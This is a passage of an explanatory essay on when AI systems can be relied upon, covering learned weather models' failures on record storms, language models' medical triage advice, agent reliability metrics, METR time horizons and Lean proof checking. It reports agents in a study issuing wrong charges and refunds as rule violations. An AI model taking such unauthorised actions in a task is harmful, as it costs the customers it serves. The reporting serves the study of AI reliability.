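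The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) also runs both kinds. It built its learned models by retraining Google DeepMind's GraphCast, partly on its own data. According to NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*, the learned ensemble gains about a day of forecast skill over the physics-based one, and a hybrid that pools 31 forecasts from each consistently beats both. NOAA (2025) found that its single-forecast learned model was better at predicting cyclone tracks five to six days ahead but somewhat worse at predicting intensity.

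Google DeepMind's cyclone model led in track accuracy during the 2025 Atlantic season. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that it also beat the US National Hurricane Center's official intensity forecasts at most time ranges. *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025) gives a preliminary average track error of 165 nautical miles at five days, compared with 360 for NOAA's main physics-based model. By early September 2026, the DeepMind model was again forecasting storm tracks more accurately than all other public models in three ocean basins, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

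Google DeepMind reports that the model's three-day forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, with average errors of about 100 km in position and 11 knots in wind speed. One referee of its *Nature* paper, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet and colleagues, 2026), had tested the live forecasts independently. In the published reviews, the referee confirmed that the forecasts were better on intensity but complained that the draft glossed over the model's limitations.

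### Removing the strongest storms from the data

These scores come from seasons whose storms mostly resembled earlier ones. Sun and colleagues studied how a learned model would handle a storm stronger than any in its training data. They called such storms "gray swans", meaning events that are physically possible but absent from the record. Because these storms are too rare to provide enough test cases, they deleted strong storms from the training data and retrained FourCastNet.

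They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. From the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, they removed every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This took out a quarter of the samples and roughly all storms of Category 3 to 5, the top three grades of hurricane. As a control, they removed a random quarter of the data but kept all the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different random starting numbers, then tested it on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that fell below 970 hPa, which is roughly Category 5 in ERA5. (ERA5's coarse grid blurs the centres of storms, so real pressures are lower.)

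The version trained on all the data and the control both forecast the strengthening of these storms fairly well, though a little too weakly. The version trained without strong storms did not. When a forecast began while the storm was still weak, the pressure fell realistically for about a day, then slowed sharply near 988 hPa and barely went below 980. The forecasts were therefore at least 10 hPa too weak and showed a Category 5 storm as a moderate Category 3. When a forecast began after the pressure had fallen below 988 hPa, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

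Nothing in the output indicated that these forecasts were wrong. The usual tests would not have revealed the problem either, because the version trained without strong storms did as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of strong cyclones. It could predict those tracks because large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and those winds were not unusual.

### A curve and a law fitted to the same points

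A small example shows how a model can be accurate inside the range of its data and badly wrong outside it. Suppose engineers measure the pressure of wind against a wall at 0, 10, 20 and 30 metres per second and get 0, 60, 240 and 540 pascals. Physics gives the form of the relationship, in which pressure is proportional to the square of the speed v. The measurements fix the one unknown number:

pressure = 0.6 v²

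A flexible curve made from the same ReLU units as the ACAS Xu networks also fits all four points exactly:

pressure = 6v + 12 max(0, v − 10) + 12 max(0, v − 20)

A second curve, which subtracts 30 max(0, v − 30) from the first, fits the measurements equally well. The extra term is zero at every speed up to 30, so the measurements provide no evidence for or against it.

| Wind speed (m/s) | Physical law (pascals) | First curve | Second curve |
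|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 375 | 390 | 390 |
| 40 | 960 | 840 | 540 |
| 50 | 1,500 | 1,140 | 540 |
| 70 | 2,940 | 1,740 | 540 |

At 25 metres per second, where the curves interpolate between two measurements, both are within 4% of the law. At 70 metres per second, about where Category 5 begins, the first curve is 41% too low and the second is 82% too low. The second curve stops rising at the edge of its data, somewhat like the retrained FourCastNet. Adding the extra term instead of subtracting it would happen to give exactly the right answer at 70.

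The law extrapolates well because the relationship it describes still holds at higher speeds. But a law can fail outside its range, as the law of springs does once a spring is overstretched. Physics-based weather models also contain formulas tuned to ordinary conditions, so these models have an advantage in predicting unprecedented weather only to the extent that their equations still apply.

### Why the model could transfer between oceans

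Sun and colleagues also trained one version without the strong storms from the western Pacific and another without those from the North Atlantic, then tested each on Category 5 storms in the basin whose strong storms had been left out. Both did much better than the version trained without any strong tropical storms. They forecast strengthening for every storm, often to pressures well below 970 hPa, and for 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms their forecasts were about as good as those from the version trained on the full data. The researchers suggest that the remaining gap may simply reflect the smaller number of strong storms in training.

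They found this surprising because the inputs implicitly reveal the location. The network could have learned that strong storms do not happen in the Atlantic, much as the pneumonia detector learned that patients at one hospital were more likely to be ill.

The likely explanation is that strong storms develop in the same way in both oceans. Condensing water vapour heats the air, and the winds are fastest close to the centre. Examples from the Pacific therefore show how a storm at 960 hPa changes over the next six hours in either ocean. Weaker storms don't contain that information, however many there are and whichever ocean they come from. The network was close to interpolating when it forecast a familiar kind of storm in a new place, but it had to extrapolate when a storm was stronger than any in its training data.

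The data without strong tropical storms still contained many higher-latitude storms below 988 hPa, but these did not help the network. They draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, and their winds depend less closely on pressure. The network needed examples of the process that drives tropical storms, at a similar strength.

Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, fits this account. *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (WLRN, 2026) gives its lowest pressure as 892 millibars (hPa) and its winds as about 185 mph. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reports that Google's model made forecasters unusually confident, about three days ahead, that Melissa would strengthen rapidly. This was an impressive forecast of a rare but not unprecedented event, since Hurricane Wilma had reached 882 millibars in 2005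 and several Pacific typhoons have been stronger still.

The experiment also tested whether the network had learned a piece of physics. In a mature cyclone, above the air nearest the surface, the forces on the circling wind nearly balance:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here V is the wind speed, r the distance from the centre, Z the height of a surface of constant pressure, g the acceleration due to gravity and f a term for the Earth's rotation. ERA5 satisfies this equation. FourCastNet's forecasts violated it within about 200 km of the centre, and the version trained on all the data did so about as badly as the version trained without strong storms. So a model can forecast a storm's strength fairly well without reproducing the balance of forces. Constraining the network to satisfy the equation might therefore not fix its failure on stronger storms.

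FourCastNet is an early model, and Sun and colleagues chose it partly because retraining it takes little compute. They predict that newer models will share its inability to extrapolate because they learn in a similar way. Some evidence suggests that newer models capture more of a storm's structure. In Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues' *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), two recent models reproduced how wind and pressure vary together in cyclones, once the researchers had removed the models' errors in the overall strength of each.

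### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026; earlier version 2025) looked for the same weakness in unaltered models in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than anything at the same place in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each place and time counts separately, so one heatwave can account for thousands of records.

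Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast and two Chinese models, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. Across all weather, the learned models beat HRES on wind, and all but Pangu-Weather beat it on temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate at nearly every forecast range. The learned models forecast too few records and made them too mild, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. With a hard cap, a heat record broken by 5°C would be forecast at least 5°C too low. HRES's errors grew much less, and for cold records they hardly grew at all.

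The learned models also tended to err on the same events, possibly because they were trained on the same data. A forecaster who consulted all three would therefore have had less protection against error than three independent models would have given.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison was unfair. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested each give a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error, which rewards forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. If a town has an even chance of 30°C or 40°C tomorrow, such a model forecasts 35°C, so it never forecasts a record of 40°C even if it has learned the odds correctly. HRES instead calculates one possible outcome, and might forecast 40°C half the time.

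Averaging could explain why the learned models forecast too few records, but not why their errors were larger. If 30°C and 40°C are equally likely, a model that averages them forecasts 35°C. On days that reach 40°C, that forecast is wrong by 5 degrees, a squared error of 25. A forecast that picks 30°C or 40°C at random has a squared error of 100 or 0 on those days, which averages 50. Averaging alone should therefore have given the learned models smaller errors, even on record days, so HRES must have had some systematic advantage. Its finer grid may be part of the reason. HRES may also forecast extremes too readily, which looks like skill if researchers examine only the days that turned out extreme. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by selecting days on which the models had forecast records, and HRES still did better.

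Wessel and colleagues then compared ensembles, which give a range of outcomes and so avoid the problem with averages. They tested two Google models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They also tested that ensemble with a simple statistical correction based on its past errors.

| Ensemble | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
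|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, with correction | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% |

On record days, across forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead, the average of the raw physics-based ensemble had a typical error of 2.8 to 4.1°C, against 1.4 to 2.9°C for the corrected physics-based ensemble and the two learned ones. The corrected ensemble did as well as the learned ones on this measure. Much of the raw ensemble's error was therefore consistent, and simple statistics could remove it. But the learned ensembles gave better probabilities. For forecasts three days ahead, their scores for predicting whether a record would occur were 21% and 24% better than the raw ensemble's, while the corrected ensemble's score was 14% better.

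The result depends partly on which data the forecasts are checked against. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 instead of ECMWF's own starting conditions, the learned models no longer consistently outperformed the physics-based one. The two sources agreed on fewer than half of the records. The learned models led again when checked against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin. About half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with just over 60% for the physics-based ensemble.

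The study is good evidence that the best learned ensembles of 2026 are no worse than physics-based ones at forecasting record heat, but it covers one year and leaves out cold and wind. Wessel and colleagues also acknowledge that it doesn't rule out a problem with extrapolation. A temperature that breaks the record in London is ordinary in Seville, so a global model's training data often include temperatures as high as a local record. Both studies of records are therefore more like the experiment in which Sun and colleagues removed storms from one ocean than the one in which they removed them everywhere.

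### Attempts at repair

Peak cyclone winds remain harder for learned models to forecast than heat. Chalumeau and colleagues compared learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 cyclones. WeatherNext 2, a learned ensemble, gave better probabilities for a storm's location in about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. But it underestimated the strongest winds, and ECMWF's ensemble came closer. The errors resembled those in ERA5, which also underestimates cyclone winds, even though developers had later retrained the models on sharper data.

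One remedy is to train a second system to predict a weather model's errors so that they can be corrected. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) did this for AIFS in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, using storms from 2016 to 2024. On storms from 2025, the correction reduced the average bias in wind speed from almost −29 knots to about −2. For storms that strengthened rapidly, the typical error fell from about 70 knots to 23. The corrected model performed about as well as Google's, which had learned from global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 observed storms. All the systems still underestimated the peak of some rapidly strengthening storms. Because the correction was learned from past storms, it is not guaranteed to work for a storm stronger than all of them.

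Another approach is to create the missing examples. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) slightly changed the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which had moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In the altered simulation, the storm turned west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. Developers could train on such storms, but what a network learned from them would be only as accurate as the simulation. Sun and colleagues preferred physics-based simulations because nobody had shown that a learned model could generate realistic storms beyond its own training data.

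Developers can also build physical limits into a network. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that such limits substantially improved rain forecasts. These limits rule out some impossible outputs, but a forecast can be physically reasonable and still much too mild.

### When experience deserves confidence

Psychologists have studied a similar question about human experts. Daniel Kahneman was known for showing how intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein for showing how well experienced firefighters use it. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that intuition deserves confidence only when the environment is regular enough for cues to predict what will happen, and the person has had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Feeling confident in an intuition is not evidence that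 either condition holds.

Both conditions concern how someone learned, so they apply reasonably well to a network. Ordinary weather meets them, because similar patterns of pressure and wind usually lead to similar weather, and feedback arrives within hours. At six-hour intervals, the years 1979 to 2015 provide about 54,000 snapshots of the atmosphere, each with a record of what happened next at every point on the globe, which is more thorough practice than most human experts have had.

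A model has had no feedback on unprecedented storms. Regularity also fails in the sense that matters for learning, because the cues that worked for weaker storms may mislead even though the laws of physics are the same. In Sun and colleagues' reduced training data, no tropical storm went below 988 hPa, so a storm close to that limit could only level off or weaken. The network learned this regularity correctly, but it didn't hold for the test storms.

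Some rare events fall between these cases because they have a few precedents. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall, but worse for the few typhoons that turned suddenly, such as Khanun in 2023. A model's good average accuracy is therefore less reason to trust it when a storm behaves unusually, and an automatic detector of unfamiliar input can help only if it can recognise that behaviour as unusual.

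### How forecasters combine the two kinds of model

Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center began using learned models in their daily work in June 2025, and in 2026 they added Google's model to some of the model blends that guide their official forecasts. Dan Brown, who heads the center's operations division, says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that a single model can "wildly flip" its forecast from one run to the next. Specialists therefore judge which models suit each storm and combine them. According to the center's own review of the 2025 season, its forecasters predicted rapid strengthening better than the models they consulted.

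Some meteorologists are uneasy about this reliance. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy says he does not know why the Google model gets the right answer. But the same report describes how the model did better than conventional ones on Hurricane Isaias in October 2026. Conventional models at first forecast that the storm would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while Google's forecast from the start that it would head towards the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore.

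Blending forecasts works because different models make different errors. If two forecasts have independent errors of the same typical size, the typical error of their average is about 29% smaller. This may be why NOAA's hybrid ensemble is more accurate than either of the ensembles it combines. But averaging can hide a warning. If a physics-based model correctly forecasts an unprecedented 880 hPa and a learned model goes no lower than 920, the average is 900, which looks like a storm forecasters have seen before. It is then safer to look at the two forecasts separately and prepare for the worse one until there is a reason to dismiss it.

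Disagreement between the models is a reason for forecasters to check before relying on either, although, as Isaias showed, it doesn't reveal which is right. Zhang and colleagues recommend continuing to fund and run both kinds, because the learned models they tested did worse than HRES in the record-breaking weather that can do the most harm. Most learned models also still depend on physics-based ones for their training data and for the description of the current atmosphere from which each forecast starts, so a centre that shut down its physics-based model would lose that support as well as a second forecast for comparison.

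## Language models with and without a checker

People can tell within days whether a weather forecast was right, but they often act on a language model's answer without ever finding out whether it was. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, then trained further with rewards for answers that people approve of or that pass an automatic test. The same kind of model can tell a patient whether a headache needs an ambulance and can write a proof of a theorem. A small program can check every step of the proof, but nothing checks the medical advice before the patient acts on it. The model is therefore far easier to rely on for proofs, even if it makes as many mistakes in them as in medical advice.

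### Health advice from models to the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested three language models from 2024: GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might indicate. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to one of the models or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew.

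| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a language model chose the right course of action about as often as the control group. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, and it was also better at naming the most serious conditions.

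The models suggested a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenario. This drop of about 26 percentage points occurred because the model either did not receive the facts or misread them. People's final answers included a relevant condition even less often, by at least another 34 points. The models suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and people were not very good at picking out the correct ones.

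Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the person's first message left out important information, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made errors. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The usual tests would not have predicted these results. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. When another language model played the patient, the results were better than real people's and only weakly related to them.

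These models are more than two years old. Newer ones may ask better questions, but the study cannot show how well they would do. Its lesson about method does not depend on the models' age, because a model's score when it is given all the facts does not measure how people fare when they have to supply those facts themselves.

### How often a newer system missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service of the GPT-5 generation, in January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested its advice on how urgently someone needs care (triage) in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine and presented each under 16 conditions, varying details such as whether a relative played down the symptoms, which produced 960 responses.

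The system recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. But it told some patients with failing breathing or diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, its advice often changed, usually towards less urgent care, when a friend or relative in the scenario played down the symptoms.

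The researchers chose demanding cases and made the system pick one of four lettered answers, so the 52% does not estimate how often the service fails its users. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the test on five models from the same period. When they let the models respond freely to messages written the way patients write, accuracy rose by about six percentage points, and correct triage of an asthma case rose from 48% to 80%.

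That reply weakens the headline figure. But if the form of the answer changes whether a model recognises an asthma emergency, the model's performance in one format is poor evidence of its performance in another. The replication also did not use real patients, whose omissions greatly worsened the results in Bean's study.

### Why a more capable model may not be a more reliable one

Capability tests usually report the share of tasks a model gets right, but two models with the same share can differ greatly in how safely people can rely on them. Suppose two agents (language models that use software tools to carry out tasks) each have an 80% success rate on the same 100 tasks. Agent A always succeeds on the same 80 tasks and fails on the other 20. Agent B succeeds in four out of five attempts at each task. A hospital could give Agent A the 80 tasks it succeeds on and leave the rest to staff, but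 it could not let Agent B do any of the tasks unsupervised.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, first circulated in February, turned this difference into a number. If p is the share of repeated runs in which an agent succeeds at a task,

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

Agent A scores 1. Agent B scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36.

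This is one of twelve measures, which the researchers sort into four dimensions borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models were tested on 165 tasks from GAIA, which required browsing the web and working with files, and on τ-bench, which simulated an airline's customer service.

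| Dimension | How they measured it | How it changed across releases |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared the outcomes, the actions taken and the cost | Little improvement, with low outcome consistency in every model |
| Robustness | Reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with 20% probability | Already high for tool failures and formats; modest gains on rewording, which still upsets many models |
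| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task | Confidence now matches average success much better, but on GAIA it is no better at separating successes from failures |
| Safety | Used another model to find broken rules and rate the harm | Clearly fewer violations; wrong charges and refunds were the most common |

An agent that succeeds at 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. For that, the agent must report higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong, and this ability has not improved on GAIA.

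The safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity of violations. Severity runs from 0.25 for minor harm to 1 for serious harm, so an agent that does something disastrous in one task in a hundred would still score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide the rare events that matter most.

Over two years of new models, reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can attempt a task in more ways and does not always use the same one.

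Rabanser and colleagues describe all four dimensions as independent of capability, which is too strong. A model that gets everything right has an outcome consistency of 1 by definition, and one that succeeds 99% of the time on every task scores 0.96, so consistency would improve if accuracy rose far enough. The evidence also comes from only two sets of tasks, neither of them medical, with one software set-up for each. The test's answer key can also be wrong. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. Removing the faulty tasks made nearly all the agents look better calibrated, because confident, correct answers were no longer marked wrong.

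### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of progress in AI agents, METR's 50% time horizon, sets a much lower standard of success than safety-critical work does. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of success from the time a person would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long an agent can safely work alone.

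*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Despite this very fast progress, an agent still fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon.

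METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's December 2025 results as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. METR reports no horizon for 99%. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result completely.

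A calculation shows how little the published figures reveal about 99%. METR's type of curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person would need, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls. For Claude Opus 4.5, h is 289 minutes, and the 27-minute figure makes β about 0.58. Setting the chance of success to 99% then gives a horizon of about seven seconds. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a different model in 2025, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. That model puts the 99% horizon at 1/69 of the 50% horizon, or about four minutes. Neither figure is a measurement, and they differ by a factor of more than 30.

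The first curve is doubtful at the short end in any case. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 of the tasks and found that, among those that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, length makes almost no difference to difficulty for AI. The trend in time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error changed the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

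METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar upward trend. If so, they will rise fast, but nobody knows from what starting point. For GPT-5, at least, failures were partly predictable from the task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and varied on the rest. Someone who could tell in advance which group a task was in could rely on the model far more than its 50% success rate suggests.

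Agents do less well on work that has no automatic test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The estimates use data that the two companies published about their own researchers' work. METR's chart had put the equivalent task length at four hours for a leading model early in 2026. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because METR's times come from people new to the project, who may need up to ten times as long as an expert. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure himself. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Hong tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

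Training is part of the reason. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning, in which a computer rewards successful attempts, has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the result. The method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. In METR's update, models had to design tests that METR's staff could use in their research, and the staff judged none of the tests useful.

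### Twenty steps in a row

Small differences in reliability compound when a task has many steps. Suppose an agent arranges a patient's hospital discharge in 20 steps, such as listing the medicines, checking them for interactions and booking a blood test, and an error in any step spoils the result. If errors are independent and equally likely at each step, the chance of a correct discharge is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power of 20.

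| Success per step | All 20 steps correct | Spoiled discharges per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 81.8% | 182 |
| 99.9% | 98.0% | 20 |

To spoil only one discharge in 1,000, the agent could make no more than one error in about 20,000 steps.

The figure of 182 spoiled discharges in 1,000 assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful. At the other extreme, all the errors could fall on the same few difficult patients, and an agent that gets 99% of steps right would then spoil only 10. Testing single steps cannot distinguish these cases, so developers have to test the whole task.

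A checker can do as much good as a better model. Suppose a checker inspects each step, catches nine errors in ten and makes the agent try once more. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would then complete about 97.8% of the discharges correctly, nearly as many as an unchecked agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes. This assumes that the second attempt is no more likely to fail than the first, which may be untrue if the agent misunderstood the patient's notes.

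### How Lean accepts or rejects a proof

In mathematics the checker can be nearly perfect. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics that a computer can check. According to thezvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #196*, Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Lean can check either version without anyone reading it, while a person reading one line per second without a break would need about 200 days for the first and 21 hours for the second.

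Lean treats a statement as a description of what a proof of it must look like. A proof of "p and q", for example, has to be a pair whose first part proves p and whose second part proves q. Suppose we already have such a pair, h, and want to prove "q and p". If h.1 and h.2 are the two parts of h, the proof is

⟨h.2, h.1⟩

Lean's kernel, the small program that ultimately accepts or rejects a proof, checks each place in turn. The first needs a proof of q, and h.2 is one. The second needs a proof of p, and h.1 is one, so the kernel accepts the proof. If someone writes ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ instead, the kernel finds a proof of p where it needs a proof of q and rejects the whole proof. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would contain far more steps, but the kernel would check each one in the same mechanical way.

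The kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who or what wrote it, how confident the writer was or how many attempts failed first. If each independent attempt by a model has a 1 in 100 chance of producing a correct proof, about 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one. The kernel rejects the failures, so the model's unreliability adds only computing time. Without a checker, someone who accepted the model's first proof would get a wrong one 99 times in 100.

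The checker has to be very good for this to work. If a model is right with probability p, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also lets through a wrong one with probability f, then

chance that an accepted answer is wrong = (1 − p)f / [p + (1 − p)f]

A weaker model needs a more reliable checker to keep wrong answers rare among those accepted. When p and f are both 1%, about half of the accepted answers are wrong, even though the checker catches 99% of the errors. If p stays at 1% and f falls to one in a million, only about one accepted answer in 10,000 is wrong.

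### What people still have to trust

A mistake in the kernel could let a false proof through. This has happened with other proof checkers, and the developers of Rocq, an older system, publish a list of its known critical bugs. But the kernel is small compared with the proofs it checks, many people have studied it, and programmers have written separate versions that can recheck a proof. Lean can also list the axioms a proof depends on, which exposes the common trick of using the command "sorry" to make Lean accept a step without proof.

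The more likely source of trouble is the statement. In ordinary mathematical language, the Riemann hypothesis reads:

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, ..., then the real part of s is 1/2

Here ζ is the zeta function, which takes a complex number s and returns another. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes its formal version of this sentence, but not that the formal version means what mathematicians mean. If a file defined ζ as always equal to 1, ζ would have no zeros, so the statement would be trivially true and the kernel would correctly accept a one-line proof. Lean also rounds down when it divides whole numbers, so even "1/2" equals 0 unless the writer specifies real numbers.

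Mathematicians reduce this risk by using a shared library, Mathlib. People have already used its definition of ζ to prove familiar facts, such as that ζ(2) equals π²/6, and those proofs would probably have failed if the definition were wrong. A person who wants to rely on a machine-written proof then has to read only the statement and any new definitions, which are usually a tiny fraction of the whole.

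Mistakes of this kind do occur. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved in Lean a statement listed as problem 124 in a catalogue of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The checker correctly accepted the proof, but mathematicians soon noticed that the listed version left out a restriction found in an earlier paper, making it much easier than the problem people cared about.

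### Software proved against a specification

The same approach works for software, because theorems can also be about programs. A language model writes a program and a proof that the program meets a specification, and a checker accepts or rejects the pair. Users then rely on fixed, proved code, so the unreliability of the model that wrote it no longer matters.

There is good evidence that proof removes errors that testing misses. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random programs to test compilers, which translate programmers' code into machine instructions. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested had some. In CompCert, a compiler whose core has been mathematically proved correct, they found bugs only in the parts the proof did not cover.

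Until recently such proofs took experts years, but language models have changed that. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write programs with proofs for 12,504 formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three languages for verified software. The rates differ partly because Dafny automates much of each proof. Most of the tasks were closer in size to programming exercises than to the software of an insulin pump. The rates are also more than a year old, and models have improved especially quickly at work that a program can check.

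Models have quickly become better at finding proofs on *VERINA* (Ye and colleagues, 2025), a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean. The best model originally tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks but found proofs for only 3.6% in one attempt. Aristotle later raised the proof rate to 96.8%. The original test also asked models to write the specifications themselves, and o4-mini's were both sound and complete for only 51.0% of the tasks. As proofs become easy, serious mistakes become most likely in the specification, the one part that no proof can check.

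Consider an invented program that calculates a drug dose of 10 mg per kilogram of body weight, up to a maximum of 500 mg. A first specification might require that the dose never exceed either limit. A program that always returns zero meets it, and a checker would accept the proof, though the patient would get no medicine. A better specification requires the dose to equal the smaller of the two limits:

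dose = min(10 × weight, 500)

The weight entered can still be wrong. If a nurse enters a 20 kg child's weight in pounds, as 44, the program returns 440 mg instead of 200 mg. The proof remains valid because it applies to the number the program received.

Software that has been proved correct can still fail when the assumptions around the proof are wrong. Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three distributed systems that their developers had proved correct and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or return wrong results. The bugs came from assumptions around the proofs, mostly about how the verified code connected to unverified code, and not from the parts that the proofs covered.

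### Why triage has no such checker

Checking triage the way Lean checks a proof would require someone to specify exactly which patient messages call for an ambulance. The same obstacle prevents engineers from specifying a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Patients describe a heart attack as pressure, indigestion, a bad feeling or a sore jaw, but most people with a sore jaw are not having a heart attack.

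"Never miss an emergency" is easy to specify, but a program can satisfy it by sending everyone to hospital. The program must also avoid sending people who are not seriously ill, and finding out who is seriously ill may take an examination, a blood test or several days. In Bean's study, the researchers could mark the answers only because doctors had invented the patients and agreed on the right course of action beforehand.

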